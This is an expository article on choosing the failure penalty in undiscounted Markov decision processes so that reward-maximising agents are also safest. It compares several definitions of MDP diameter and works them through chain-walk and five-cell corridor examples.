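# Measuring the size of a Markov decision process to set the penalty for unsafe outcomes

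## The problem: a penalty for failure in a task that must end

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The reward is a numerical signal that the task's designer sets. A delivery robot might lose one point at every time step, so that short routes earn a higher total than long ones. Most tasks also have outcomes that the designer badly wants to avoid, such as the robot hitting a person or a drone leaving its flight corridor. The simplest way to discourage such an outcome is to give it a large negative reward, called a penalty, but it is hard to choose how large the penalty should be.

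If the penalty for crashing is smaller than the total step penalties an agent avoids by ending the episode early, crashing is the best behaviour under the rewards as written. More training makes this worse, since a better-trained agent crashes more reliably. If the penalty is too large, learning slows down. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL* (short for "reward-only safe reinforcement learning"), saw both effects when they tried penalties between 0 and 5 in a small gridworld with one lava square. Small penalties produced policies that ended episodes early in the lava, and large ones lengthened the time to convergence.

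A penalty that is too small is worse than one that is too large, because it leaves the agent unsafe even after perfect training, while an overly large one wastes training time. People may therefore choose a very large penalty without working out how large it needs to be, and in practice they often guess. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its own method with two ordinary agents that pay a penalty for leaving the safe region, set at 1 for one agent and 1,000 for the other. In the experiments with a quadrotor, a small four-rotor drone, the penalised agent started from a policy that could already follow a flight path, because its exploration might otherwise have been poor. Trying two values this far apart is reasonable when comparing methods, but less so when setting the penalty for a machine that is meant to be deployed.

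Many researchers avoid the penalty by training the agent to keep a separate cost signal under a threshold. Somebody then has to choose the cost signal and the threshold, which Nangue Tasse and colleagues think can be as difficult as designing a reward. Three years later, in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, much the same group (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) still describe designing either the reward or the cost signal as non-trivial, and say that the difficulty can grow with the complexity of the task.

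There is still a principled way to approach setting the penalty. A penalty works when it outweighs whatever the agent could gain or save by failing. That amount depends on how long the agent may otherwise spend in the environment, and therefore on the environment's size, which needs a careful definition.

### The model and the aim

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each transition. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state. The value of a policy at a state is the total reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. An optimal policy has the highest possible value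 at every state.

The total weights every step equally, so a point lost a thousand steps from now counts as much as a point lost immediately. Much of reinforcement learning instead uses discounting, which shrinks later rewards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) examines how large the penalty for unsafe states must be in that setting.

Some states are absorbing, meaning that the agent never leaves them and reaching one ends the episode. A few of these are goals, and others are unsafe states, which count as failure. When the agent enters an unsafe state, it receives the reward −P instead of the ordinary reward for that step, where the penalty P is positive. Some papers, such as *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, subtract the penalty from the ordinary reward, so the same behaviour needs a slightly different penalty. This model does not cover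 harm that does not end the episode, such as a robot scraping a wall and driving on.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues call a policy safe if, from every starting state, it has the lowest probability of ending in an unsafe state of any policy that is sure to end the task. They use this relative standard because an agent often can't avoid every failure. A gust of wind, for example, may carry a drone into a wall whatever its controller does. "Safest policy" is a better name, because even the safest policy may fail often in a hazardous environment. Since the standard applies from every starting state, it excludes a policy that minimizes risk along its usual route but not after a slip.

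The aim is to choose P so that every optimal policy is a safest policy. If that works, the agent needs no second objective or special algorithm, because maximizing reward also makes it as safe as the environment permits.

### Tasks that must end

An undiscounted total reward over an unlimited number of steps may be infinite or may not exist, so the model must meet some conditions for an optimal policy to be well defined. The usual conditions come from the theory of the stochastic shortest-path problem (SSP). In the ordinary shortest-path problem, a traveller chooses the next junction at each step and wants the shortest route to a fixed destination. In the stochastic version, the traveller chooses an action that determines only the probabilities of the next junction, and wants to reach the destination at the lowest expected cost. Since a cost is a negative reward, an SSP is an undiscounted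 MDP with an absorbing state.

According to Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis's 1991 paper, *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, Eaton and Zadeh first formulated the problem as one of pursuit, in which a pursuer wants to intercept a randomly moving target in the least expected time. Later writers called it the first passage problem and transient programming, and Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis added a fourth name, the stochastic shortest path problem.

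Their paper contributed a theory that allows positive and negative costs in the same problem. The general theory of Markov decision problems had covered only tasks in which all costs have the same sign. Anyone who sets a penalty needs the mixed case, since tasks with penalties often reward success and penalize time taken. The lava gridworld of Nangue Tasse and colleagues, for example, gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.1 at each step.

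Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis call a policy proper if it reaches the destination with probability 1 from every state, and improper otherwise. They then assume the following:

- At least one proper policy exists.
- Every improper policy has an infinite expected cost from at least one state.

They add a technical condition on the set of actions, which holds automatically when the number of actions is finite.

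A proper policy need not be safe. In a task with penalties, the "destination" includes every absorbing state, even the unsafe ones, and the penalty is part of the reward for the last step. If hitting a wall ends the episode, a robot that drives straight into the wall is following a proper policy. The theory ensures only that the agent reaches some absorbing state, so the rewards have to make it prefer a safe one.

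Under these assumptions, some optimal policy is proper. To see why, we can start with any proper policy and calculate its expected cost from every state. We then define a new policy that chooses, at each state, the action with the lowest total of immediate cost and the old policy's expected cost from wherever the action leads. If the agent follows the new policy for any number of steps and then returns to the old one, its expected cost is no higher than if it had followed the old policy throughout. The accumulated cost of the new policy therefore stays below a fixed bound from every state. An improper policy's cost would exceed any bound from at least one state, so the new policy must also be proper.

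Now repeat the step. Each round lowers the cost from at least one state, and with finitely many states and actions there are only finitely many policies to go through, so the process stops. It stops at a proper policy that no change of action improves. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis prove that no other policy does better, not even one that changes its rule as time passes. In terms of rewards, the value V of this policy satisfies Bellman's equation,

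V(s) = max over actions a of Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + V(s′)],

where R is the reward for a transition, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V is zero at absorbing states. No other function satisfies it. This uniqueness is useful in practice, because it lets a designer compute the optimal policy by solving the equation, without worrying that the solution belongs to some other policy.

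*Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions* (Bertsekas and Yu, 2013) shows why the condition about infinite cost matters, using an example with a single state and two actions, staying at cost a and leaving at cost b. If a is positive, staying forever costs infinitely much, so the optimal policy leaves, however large b is. If a is zero and b is positive, the optimal policy never leaves, because staying costs nothing. If a is negative, the agent earns something on every step it stays, so its total earnings grow without limit.

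Suppose a designer sets no penalty for time, no reward for success and a heavy penalty for failure. If every route to the goal carries some risk and the agent has a safe place to wait, the optimal policy is to wait there forever, which avoids failure but leaves the task undone.

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis describe a subtler problem in a task with two states. The agent can move between them for free, and an exit from one of them pays 1. The optimal policy takes the exit, so the correct value of both states is 1. But any higher value shared by both states, such as 2 or 50, also satisfies Bellman's equation, because moving to the other state then appears to be worth more than exiting. An algorithm that starts from too high an estimate may therefore never correct it, even though the task looks harmless and the best policy ends.

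Giving every step a positive cost removes both problems. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path* that an improper policy has an infinite expected running time from at least one state, so if every action has a positive cost, the policy's expected cost from that state is also infinite. Where some actions have zero cost, they raise each cost to a small positive minimum and then let that minimum shrink towards zero, which leads to the best proper policy. A reward for merely staying in operation has the opposite effect and can break the condition.

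### Why the number of steps matters

From every state, a proper policy reaches the end in a finite expected number of steps, T, which depends on the policy and the starting state. If each step brings a reward between Rmin and Rmax, the expected total reward lies between Rmin · T and Rmax · T. Nothing else limits the total, because later rewards are not discounted. If every step costs 1, a policy's expected cost is its expected number of steps. Tarbouriech, Garcelon and colleagues (2020) use this fact in *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* to treat such tasks as problems of reaching the end as quickly as possible.

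The same authors give an example that shows why total cost, rather than average cost per step, is the right quantity to use. An agent can stay where it is at a low cost per step, or finish at once at more than twice that cost. If the task restarts after each finish and the designer judges the agent by its average cost per step, the best policy is to stay forever. If the designer judges it by total cost, the best policy is to finish at once, because the total cost of staying grows without limit.

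In an SSP, the agent's incentive to fail therefore depends on the length of the episode. Each further step may bring a negative reward, and entering an unsafe state prevents any more of them, so the agent avoids more negative reward by failing when the safe route is longer. The agent may also accept failure in exchange for a gain, for instance when a dangerous route passes through states with high rewards, and this possible gain also grows with the number of steps on which the agent can collect them.

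### A chain of four states

Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate the problem with the chain-walk, an MDP small enough to solve by hand. The agent starts in s0. The state s1 is unsafe, s3 is the safe goal, and s2 lies on the way to s3. The agent has two actions, a1 and a2, and a number p between 0 and 1 sets how random the environment is.

| Current state | Action | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | a1 | to s2 with probability 1 − p, to s1 with probability p |
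| s0 | a2 | to s2 with probability p, to s1 with probability 1 − p |
| s2 | a1 or a2 | to s3 with probability 1 − p, otherwise the agent stays in s2 |

Each step has a cost of 1, except a step into s1, which has a cost of P, the penalty. Once the agent reaches s1 or s3, it stays there and incurs no further cost. As long as p is below 1, every policy in this MDP is proper, so both SSP conditions hold. The choice of action in s2 makes no difference, so only the choice in s0 matters. From s0, the agent can fail in one step but needs at least two to succeed.

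When p = 0, nothing is random. Action a1 leads from s0 to s2, and the next step leads to s3. Bellman's equation gives s2 a value of −1, and a1 in s0 a value of −1 + (−1) = −2. Action a2 leads straight to s1 and has a value of −P. If P is below 2, −P is greater than −2, so the optimal policy chooses a2 and fails every time. If P is above 2, the optimal policy chooses a1 and never fails.

As Nangue Tasse and colleagues note, charging only the ordinary step cost for entering s1 (P = 1) therefore encourages the agent to fail. Raising the penalty to P = 1.9, almost twice the cost of a normal step, does not change the optimal behaviour. The optimal policy's failure rate stays at 100% up to the threshold of P = 2 and drops to zero just beyond it. At exactly P = 2 the two actions tie, and an optimal policy may take either, so the penalty has to exceed the threshold.

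This makes it risky to tune the penalty by trial and error. A designer who doubles a penalty from 0.9 to 1.8 and sees no improvement might conclude that penalties do not work in this environment, even though a further increase of 0.3 would have solved the problem.

The threshold of 2 is also specific to this chain and these rewards. If extra states between s2 and s3 make the safe route n steps long, the threshold becomes n. With a step cost of 1, even a penalty of 1,000 is no longer enough once the safe route takes 1,000 steps, which is not a long episode for a simulated robot. If the step cost in the original chain is lowered to 0.1, the threshold falls to 0.2. A penalty can therefore be judged only relative to both the step cost and the number of steps at stake.

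Rewarding success does not remove the need to decide how large the penalty for failure should be. Under a proper policy, every episode ends exactly once, in a safe or an unsafe state, so adding the same amount to every final reward raises the total of every proper policy equally without changing their order. A bonus of 5 for each safe ending therefore has the same effect on the choice between proper policies as an extra penalty of 5 for each unsafe one. In the chain with p = 0, if entering s1 is penalized no more than an ordinary step, the bonus for reaching s3 must exceed 1. Without the bonus, the extra penalty for entering s1 must also exceed 1, which again gives a threshold of 2 for the full penalty.

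### What the designer has to know

With p = 0, the calculation needs only the cost of a step and the length of the safe route. When p is positive, the agent may have to wait in s2, so the safe route takes longer on average and the agent saves more by failing. The choice between a1 and a2 also no longer determines whether the agent fails, so the penalty has less effect on that choice. If the careful action lowers the probability of failure by only 0.1, each point of penalty adds only 0.1 points to the difference between the two actions, and the penalty must be ten times as large to balance the same saving.

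Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024), in *ROSARL*, a poster on the same work, give the name Minmax penalty to the smallest penalty that leads to safe optimal policies regardless of the task rewards. Estimating it takes three quantities:

- the range of the rewards, from the worst that a single step can bring to the best;
- the size of the environment, as an expected number of steps to the end;
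- the effect of the agent's actions on the probability of failure, which the authors call controllability.

The designer usually knows the range of the rewards because they chose them. The other two quantities are properties of the environment. Size is less straightforward than it looks, because the expected number of steps depends on where the agent starts and which policy it follows. The chain with p = 0 has only one safe route, and its length is known. But in a building with forty rooms, a robot that takes the shortest way out and one that wanders through every room first both follow proper policies, and their step counts may differ by a factor of a hundred.

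## Choosing a measure of size

To describe an environment's size with one number, a designer has to decide which starting state and policy to count. Researchers have chosen differently for different purposes. Three of the resulting measures are called "diameter", usually written D, so a designer who combines a formula from one paper with a value from another can be wrong by a factor of several hundred.

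The number of states is a poor substitute for any of these measures. The conference version of *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Auer, Jaksch and Ortner) uses an MDP with two states in one of its proofs. Each attempt to cross between them succeeds with a small probability δ, so crossing takes about 1/δ steps on average, or a thousand steps when δ = 0.001. Having many states also doesn't guarantee that any two are far apart. With S states and A actions, the trip between the two states farthest apart takes at least log_A S steps, which is only six for a million states and ten actions.

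### Counting steps in a corridor

The measures are easiest to compare in one small environment, a corridor of five cells numbered 1 to 5 from the left, with the goal beyond cell 5. The robot has two actions, left and right. Each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise takes the robot the opposite way. There is a wall at the left end, so a robot that moves left from cell 1 stays there.

Write T^π(s) for the expected number of steps from state s to an absorbing state under the policy π. The agent takes one step and then needs however many steps remain from wherever it lands:

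T^π(s) = 1 + Σ Pr(s′ | s, π(s)) · T^π(s′),

where T^π is zero at absorbing states. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) gives this recursion in a slightly different form, together with a version that takes the minimum over actions in each state and so finds the shortest expected time. (Anyone who copies the printed formula should leave the destination out of the sum, or the last step counts twice.)

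For the corridor, it helps to work with d_i, the expected time the robot needs to get from cell i to the next cell on the right. Suppose the robot always tries to move right. From cell 1 each attempt works with probability 0.8, so d_1 = 1/0.8 = 1.25. From any later cell the robot takes one step, and with probability 0.2 it lands one cell back, from where it has to cover both d_{i−1} and d_i. Therefore

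d_i = 1 + 0.2 · (d_{i−1} + d_i), or d_i = 1.25 + 0.25 · d_{i−1}.

The five values are 1.25, 1.56, 1.64, 1.66 and 1.67, and they add up to 7.78 steps from cell 1 to the goal.

If the robot always tries to move left, only its slips take it towards the goal. The two probabilities swap, which gives d_1 = 1/0.2 = 5 and d_i = 5 + 4 · d_{i−1}. The values are now 5, 25, 105, 425 and 1,705, with a total of 2,265. This policy is still proper, because five slips in a row take the robot from the wall to the goal, and such a run will eventually happen.

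| Policy | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 7.78 | 6.53 | 4.97 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 4.85 |
| Always left | 2,265 | 2,260 | 2,235 | 2,130 | 1,705 | 2,119 |

These are expected values, and single episodes vary. A robot that always moves right from cell 1 reaches the goal in exactly five steps about a third of the time, and needs more than 15 steps about 3% of the time. The expected value is still the right basis for the penalty, because the agent compares expected total rewards.

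### The fastest policy

The SSP-diameter of Tarbouriech and colleagues takes the worst starting state and, from there, the fastest policy:

D_SSP = max over states s of min over policies π of T^π(s).

In the corridor, this measure is 7.78. It is finite if some policy is sure to reach the goal from every state, and infinite if the environment contains a dead end, a state from which the goal cannot be reached. Tarbouriech and colleagues introduced it to analyse how much an agent loses while learning an unknown environment.

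With a single destination, one policy is fastest from every starting state, because the best way to continue depends only on the agent's current state. Chen, Luo and Rosenberg (2022) call it the fast policy in *Policy Optimization for Stochastic Shortest Path*. If no step costs more than c_max, the fast policy costs at most c_max · D_SSP from any state, so the optimal policy does too.

Tarbouriech and colleagues consider problems with one goal and no way to fail. If a problem has unsafe states, the designer has to decide whether reaching one counts as reaching the goal, and neither choice works well. In the chain-walk with p = 0, the agent can get from s0 to the unsafe state s1 in one step. If reaching s1 counts, the SSP-diameter is therefore 1, even though the safe route takes two steps and the penalty has to exceed 2. If only the safe goal counts, the distance from s0 is 2, which happens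 to be the right threshold. But when p is positive, even the careful action sometimes leads to s1, so no policy is sure to reach the goal and the distance is infinite.

### The slowest policy

Nangue Tasse and colleagues count every absorbing state as an arrival, whether safe or not, and replace the minimum with a second maximum:

D_slow = max over states s of max over proper policies π of T^π(s).

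They call this the diameter and describe it as the expected number of steps "required" to reach an absorbing state. The formula uses the slowest policy, though "required" could easily be read as meaning the fastest route. In the corridor, the slowest policy is to always move left, because trying to go left from a cell increases the time the robot takes to leave it to the right, whatever the robot does in the other cells. The slowest-policy diameter is therefore 2,265, about 291 times the SSP-diameter.

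The second maximum is only over deterministic proper policies. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. With finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many such policies, and each has a finite expected time to the end. The slowest-policy diameter is therefore finite whenever a proper policy exists, even when the agent cannot always avoid failure.

This works only for deterministic policies, because there is no slowest proper randomized policy. Suppose the robot never slips, and at each step it moves right with probability one in a million and left otherwise. In a corridor with one cell, it still reaches the goal with probability 1, after a million steps on average. Replacing the million with any larger number gives a slower policy that is still proper. Excluding randomized policies doesn't prevent us from finding an optimal policy, since some deterministic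 policy is always optimal.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues need the slowest policy because they want a penalty that works for any task rewards within a given range. The drawback is that the worst policies in the environment determine the size of the penalty, including policies that no trained agent would follow. Lengthening the corridor from five cells to ten roughly doubles the SSP-diameter, to 16.1, but raises the slowest-policy diameter to 2.33 million.

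It also reacts strangely to reliability:

| Probability of a slip | SSP-diameter | Slowest-policy diameter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.78 | 2,265 |
| 0.1 | 6.09 | 83,030 |
| 0.01 | 5.09 | 9.8 billion |
| 0 | 5 | 5 |

A robot that tries to move left can reach the goal only by slipping, so the slowest-policy diameter grows as slips become rarer. Without slips, a policy that moves left in even one cell can never get the robot past that cell. Such policies are improper, so the maximum excludes them and covers only the policy that always moves right.

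If the slip probability is 0.01, a designer who runs a hundred trials to measure it will see no slips more than a third of the time. The designer would then put the slowest-policy diameter at 5 when it is close to ten billion.

### The optimal policy's time and cost

Rather than taking the fastest or the slowest policy, a designer could measure the one that the rewards make optimal. Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Regret for Stochastic Shortest Path*, use two such measures. B* is an upper limit on the optimal policy's expected cost from any state, and T* is an upper limit on its expected number of steps. Taking the smallest limits that hold,

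B* is the optimal policy's largest expected cost from any starting state, and T* is its largest expected time from any starting state.

Both are finite whenever the optimal policy is proper. Cohen and colleagues need them to relate learning in an SSP to learning in tasks with a fixed number of steps. They note that

B* ≤ D_SSP ≤ T*.

The second inequality holds because the optimal policy cannot be faster than the fastest one. The first holds because the optimal policy cannot cost more than the fastest policy, which costs at most 1 per step. The first inequality therefore depends on the scale of the costs, which Cohen and colleagues assume lie between 0 and 1. If each step in the corridor costs 2, then B* is 15.56 while the SSP-diameter is still 7.78. If the largest cost per step is c_max, the first inequality becomes B* ≤ c_max · D_SSP.

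When every step costs 1, all three numbers are equal, since minimizing cost then means minimizing time. They separate when the agent can save money by being slow. Suppose that trying to move right costs 1 but trying to move left costs only 0.001. The cheapest policy in the corridor then moves left in cells 1 to 4, waiting for slips to carry the robot forward, and moves right only in cell 5. From cell 1 it costs 1.92 and takes 667.5 steps:

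1.92 ≤ 7.78 ≤ 667.5.

If every step costs at least c_min, a policy with a small total cost cannot take many steps, so the optimal policy's time T* is at most B*/c_min. Here that limit is about 1,916.

The notation varies between papers. Chen and colleagues use T* for the optimal policy's time from the initial state only, and T_max for its time from the worst state. They also define these times as one plus the expected number of steps, which makes their SSP-diameter one larger than a direct count too.

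A designer cannot use B* or T* directly to choose a penalty, because both depend on the optimal policy, which itself depends partly on the penalty. In the chain-walk with p = 0, for example, T* is either 1 or 2, depending on the penalty. The bound B* ≤ c_max · D_SSP has the same problem, because it becomes B* ≤ P · D_SSP once the penalty P is the largest cost in the task. The SSP-diameter and the slowest-policy diameter avoid this problem because they depend only on the transitions.

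### Travel between any two states

The oldest of the three diameters comes from tasks that never end. In such a task the agent collects rewards indefinitely, and the designer judges it by its average reward per step. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, say that an MDP has diameter D if, for any pair of states, some policy moves from the first to the second in at most D steps on average. Write T^π(s → s′) for the expected time from s to s′ under π. The communicating diameter is then

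D_com = max over pairs s ≠ s′ of min over policies π of T^π(s → s′).

D_com is the time that the hardest trip between two states takes under the fastest policy for that trip. Auer and colleagues explain that it belongs in a theory of learning because an agent that tries an inferior action may end up in a bad part of the environment and then need about D_com steps to get back to a good part. If the reward per step is between 0 and 1, the agent can lose up to D_com in reward during that time.

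The same reasoning limits how much better one state can be than another. Over n steps, an agent that starts in state s0 can travel to state s1 as fast as possible and then act as it would have if it had started there. The trip takes at most D_com steps on average, so the agent misses at most D_com of the rewards it would have earned from s1. The values of any two states therefore differ by at most D_com. This bound links size to reward, and a penalty relies on a similar bound because what the agent could gain by failing is also a difference between two values.

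An environment is called communicating if the agent can get from any state to any other. The communicating diameter, D_com, is finite exactly when the environment is communicating (Ortner, 2025, *Markov Chain Estimation, Approximation, and Aggregation for Average Reward Markov Decision Processes*). Tasks that end are never communicating, because the agent cannot leave an absorbing state. D_com is therefore infinite for the corridor, the chain-walk and every other task with an unsafe absorbing state.

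Tarbouriech and colleagues avoid this problem by sending the agent back to its starting state whenever it reaches the goal. In the resulting endless task, D_SSP ≤ D_com, because D_com also covers trips to the goal. If the corridor's goal returns the robot to cell 1, both equal 7.78. But if the corridor also has a side room that the robot can leave but cannot re-enter, D_com is infinite while D_SSP stays finite.

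**When the minimum and maximum change places.** Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use the diameter to limit how long an agent may need to explore a region safely. They print it with the minimum first:

D = min over policies π of max over pairs s ≠ s′ of T^π(s → s′).

In this order the agent has to choose one policy and use it for every trip. Ortner points out that the best policy for a trip generally depends on both ends of the trip, and that a single policy may have to be randomized to connect all states. For example, in a row of three cells where moves always succeed, the usual diameter is 2. But a deterministic policy has to choose either left or right in the middle cell, so it never reaches one of the two ends, and the diameter in the swapped order is infinite. If the agent may toss a coin in the middle cell, the diameter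 in the swapped order is 4.

Wachi and Sui assume that moves always succeed, and one of their experiments uses a square grid with 20 cells on each side. The usual diameter of this grid is 38, the number of steps between opposite corners. A single deterministic policy can connect all the cells only by following a closed loop that visits each cell once. The loop has 400 cells, so the swapped formula gives 399. A grid with 21 cells on each side has no such loop. If its cells are coloured like a chessboard, every move changes colour, so a closed loop must have an even number of cells, and this grid has 441. Its usual diameter is 40, but the swapped formula gives infinity.

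The printed order is probably a mistake, since the agent in Wachi and Sui's algorithm plans a separate path for each trip. The swapped diameter is never smaller than the usual one, so an upper bound on exploration time that holds with the usual diameter also holds with the swapped one, but the swapped bound may be much too loose. The order makes no difference for the SSP-diameter, because the fast policy is best from every starting state.

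**Putting rewards into the measure.** The communicating diameter ignores rewards, so it assigns the same size to an environment where a long trip is costly and one where the agent earns nearly the maximum along the way. Dai and Walter (2019), in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process*, count lost reward instead of steps:

κ = max over pairs s, s′ of min over policies π of E[Σ (r_max − r_t)],

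where r_t is the reward at step t, r_max is the largest possible reward, and the sum runs over the steps until the agent reaches s′. Since rewards lie between 0 and r_max, each step loses at most r_max, and κ ≤ r_max · D_com.

κ can be much smaller than the diameter. In Dai and Walter's example, the agent moves between two states, and each attempt to switch succeeds with probability 0.05, so the diameter is 20. One state gives a reward of 0.89 per step and the other 0.90, out of a possible 1. An agent leaving the first state loses only 0.11 on each of about 20 steps, so κ is 2.2. κ can even be finite when the diameter is infinite, if the agent cannot reach some state but can get rewards so close to the maximum elsewhere that its total loss stays finite.

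Dai and Walter use κ in place of the diameter in guarantees about learning, where it gives tighter results. A designer who has already fixed the ordinary rewards could also use a measure of this kind to avoid setting an unnecessarily large penalty. But κ depends on the rewards, and Dai and Walter show that it can change even when the rewards are rewritten in a way that leaves every policy's average reward the same, although by no more than a factor of two in a large class of environments. A designer who wants a single penalty for all rewards within a range has to assume that every step loses the full range, which means counting steps again.

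**The slowest policy in an endless task.** *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (Boone, 2025) uses the ordinary communicating diameter, D_com, and also defines a "worst diameter", D*, which is at least as large. D* is built from the diameters of individual unichain policies, so its travel times depend on one fixed policy rather than on the best policy for each trip. Under a unichain policy, the agent eventually settles into a single group of states that it keeps revisiting, whatever its starting state.

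This restriction serves the same purpose as requiring a policy to be proper. If we merge all the absorbing states of a task into one "end" state, the agent can always settle there. A policy is then unichain only if the agent cannot settle anywhere else, so it is sure to reach the end. Without the merging, a task with a goal and a separate unsafe state has no unichain policies, since the agent could settle in either. Boone's measure is therefore the closest one to the slowest-policy diameter in the theory of endless tasks, but a designer cannot apply it unchanged to a task with failures.

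### Worst case or average

All these measures take the worst starting state or the worst pair. A designer who knows how often the robot starts in each cell could instead take an average,

D_avg = Σ μ(s) · T^π(s),

where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s. The average is finite if the policy is sure to finish, in finite expected time, from every state where it might start. In the corridor with equally likely starting cells and a robot that always moves right, it is 4.85. This is a sensible number for estimating how much time a fleet of robots will spend in the corridor. It is a bad number for setting a penalty.

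To see why, suppose every cell has a hatch. Opening it is a third action, which always ends the episode in failure and costs P, while every other step costs 1. The designer sets P = 5, a little above the average. From cells 1 and 2, the expected cost of reaching the goal is more than 5, so the optimal policy opens the hatch immediately. From the other three cells, the policy moves right, but the robot sometimes slips back to cell 2 and opens the hatch there. Over all starting cells, the robot fails in about 46% of episodes. With any penalty above 7.78, the robot never opens a hatch.

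Measuring only from the real starting state causes the same problem. If the robot always starts in cell 5, it needs 1.67 steps on average to reach the goal, so P = 2 looks sufficient. With that penalty, however, the robot fails in 20% of episodes, because one move in five takes it back to cell 4, where the goal is far enough away that using the hatch gives a higher return. The incentive to fail is strongest in the states farthest from the goal, and even a policy that starts close to the goal may reach them. A safest policy also has to be safest from every state, so size should be measured from the worst state.

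### Fast and slow safe behaviour

The policy matters even more than the starting state. In the corridor, averaging over the starting cells reduces the time by 38% for the always-right policy and by only 6% for the always-left policy, while changing the policy multiplies the time by hundreds.

Guarantees about learning can use the fastest policy because a learning algorithm can switch policies. The algorithm of Tarbouriech and colleagues, for example, abandons a policy that has not reached the goal within a certain time and switches to policies designed to finish quickly. Its losses from a bad choice therefore depend on how quickly the agent can recover, not on how slow the abandoned policy would have been.

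A penalty has to work for the policy the agent keeps. With the hatches, the safest behaviour was also the fastest, and a penalty just above the 7.78 steps to the goal was enough. A penalty based on the slowest-policy diameter would have been 291 times larger than necessary.

Now remove the hatches, and suppose that each attempt to move right has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking the robot, while attempts to move left are harmless. Any policy that ever tries to move right carries some risk, so the safest policy always moves left and takes 2,265 steps from cell 1. A robot that always moves right takes fewer than 8 steps and usually survives. To make the safest policy optimal, the penalty has to outweigh a saving of more than 2,250 steps, and the SSP-diameter gives no hint that so much is at stake. (The penalty must in fact be much larger still, because the faster robot so rarely fails.)

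Both corridors have the same five cells and the same slips, and differ only in where the danger is. A designer who knows that some safest policy is fast can use that policy's expected time from the worst state, which may be close to the SSP-diameter. Without that knowledge, the slowest-policy diameter is the only one of these measures that covers both cases, though it may be far too large.

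## Computing or estimating the measure

### One policy and the fastest policy

If the designer knows the transition probabilities, finding the expected time of one policy is a matter of solving linear equations. The recursion for T^π gives one equation for each non-absorbing state, so S states give S equations in S unknowns. In matrix form they are

(I − Q) T = 1,

where Q holds the policy's probabilities of moving between non-absorbing states and the right-hand side is a column of ones. The equations have exactly one solution if the policy is proper and none if it is improper. The corridor needs five equations, and a grid with 20 cells on each side needs 400, which a laptop solves at once.

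A designer who only wants an upper bound can guess one and check it. Tarbouriech, Pirotta and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model*, rely on a lemma of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis for this. With a cost of 1 per step, the lemma says that if some numbers U(s) satisfy

U(s) ≥ 1 + Σ Pr(s′ | s, π(s)) · U(s′)

at every non-absorbing state, with U zero at absorbing states, then the policy is proper and takes at most U(s) steps from s on average. In the corridor, a robot that always tries to move right gains 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 cells per step. A natural guess for U is therefore the number of moves still to make divided by 0.6. The guess passes the check in all five cells and gives 8.33 steps from cell 1, a little above the true 7.78.

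To find the SSP-diameter, Rosenberg and Mansour (2020), in *Stochastic Shortest Path with Adversarially Changing Costs*, charge a cost of 1 for every step and compute the cheapest policy. Value iteration, a standard method for this, starts with an estimate of zero in every state and repeatedly applies

v(s) ← 1 + min over actions a of Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · v(s′).

After k rounds, v(s) is the smallest expected number of steps that the agent can spend in the environment during its first k steps. The estimates therefore rise towards the true times. In the corridor, the estimate for cell 1 is 5 after five rounds, 7.20 after ten, and within 0.03 of 7.78 after twenty.

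Stopping value iteration early gives an estimate that is too small, but the lemma can turn it into an upper bound. If one more round would raise no estimate by more than μ, and μ is below 1, then the estimates divided by 1 − μ satisfy the inequality for the greedy policy under the current estimates. In the corridor, the estimate after ten rounds is 7.20 and an eleventh round would add at most 0.172, so the SSP-diameter lies between 7.20 and 7.20/0.828 = 8.69.

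### Why the slowest policy is harder

Replacing the minimum in value iteration with a maximum gives value iteration for an ordinary MDP in which the agent earns a reward of 1 for every step it survives. If every policy is proper, the optimal value of this MDP is the slowest-policy diameter.

A simple test shows whether every policy is proper. It starts with the set of all non-absorbing states and repeatedly deletes any state in which every action has some chance of leaving the current set, until no more states can be deleted. If no states remain, every policy is proper; otherwise, the agent can stay among the remaining states forever.

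The chain-walk passes this test when p is below 1, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues computed its diameter by value iteration. The diameter is also easy to find by hand. The agent needs 1/(1 − p) steps on average from s2, and from s0 it needs two steps with a1 or an average of 1/(1 − p) with a2. The slowest-policy diameter is therefore the larger of 2 and 1/(1 − p), which is 2 for p up to 0.5 and rises to 10 at p = 0.9.

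The corridor also passes, because a slip can always carry the robot right. But value iteration is slow to find its slowest-policy diameter. No estimate can exceed k after k rounds, so it needs more than 2,265 rounds, and almost ten billion if the slip probability is 0.01. Policy iteration avoids this by solving the linear equations for one policy, then switching to the slower action in each state. Starting from the always-right policy, it reaches the always-left policy after one switch.

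The method fails when some policies are improper. Suppose there are two rooms, A and B, each with an exit and a door to the other room, and moves always succeed. The longest that a proper deterministic policy can take is two steps, for example from A to B and then out. But value iteration with a maximum never finds this answer, because it sends the robot from A to B and from B back to A, so the estimates grow by 1 in every round. The maximum has to exclude the policy that goes in circles. This can't be done one state at a time, because whether moving from A to B is acceptable depends on what the policy does in B.

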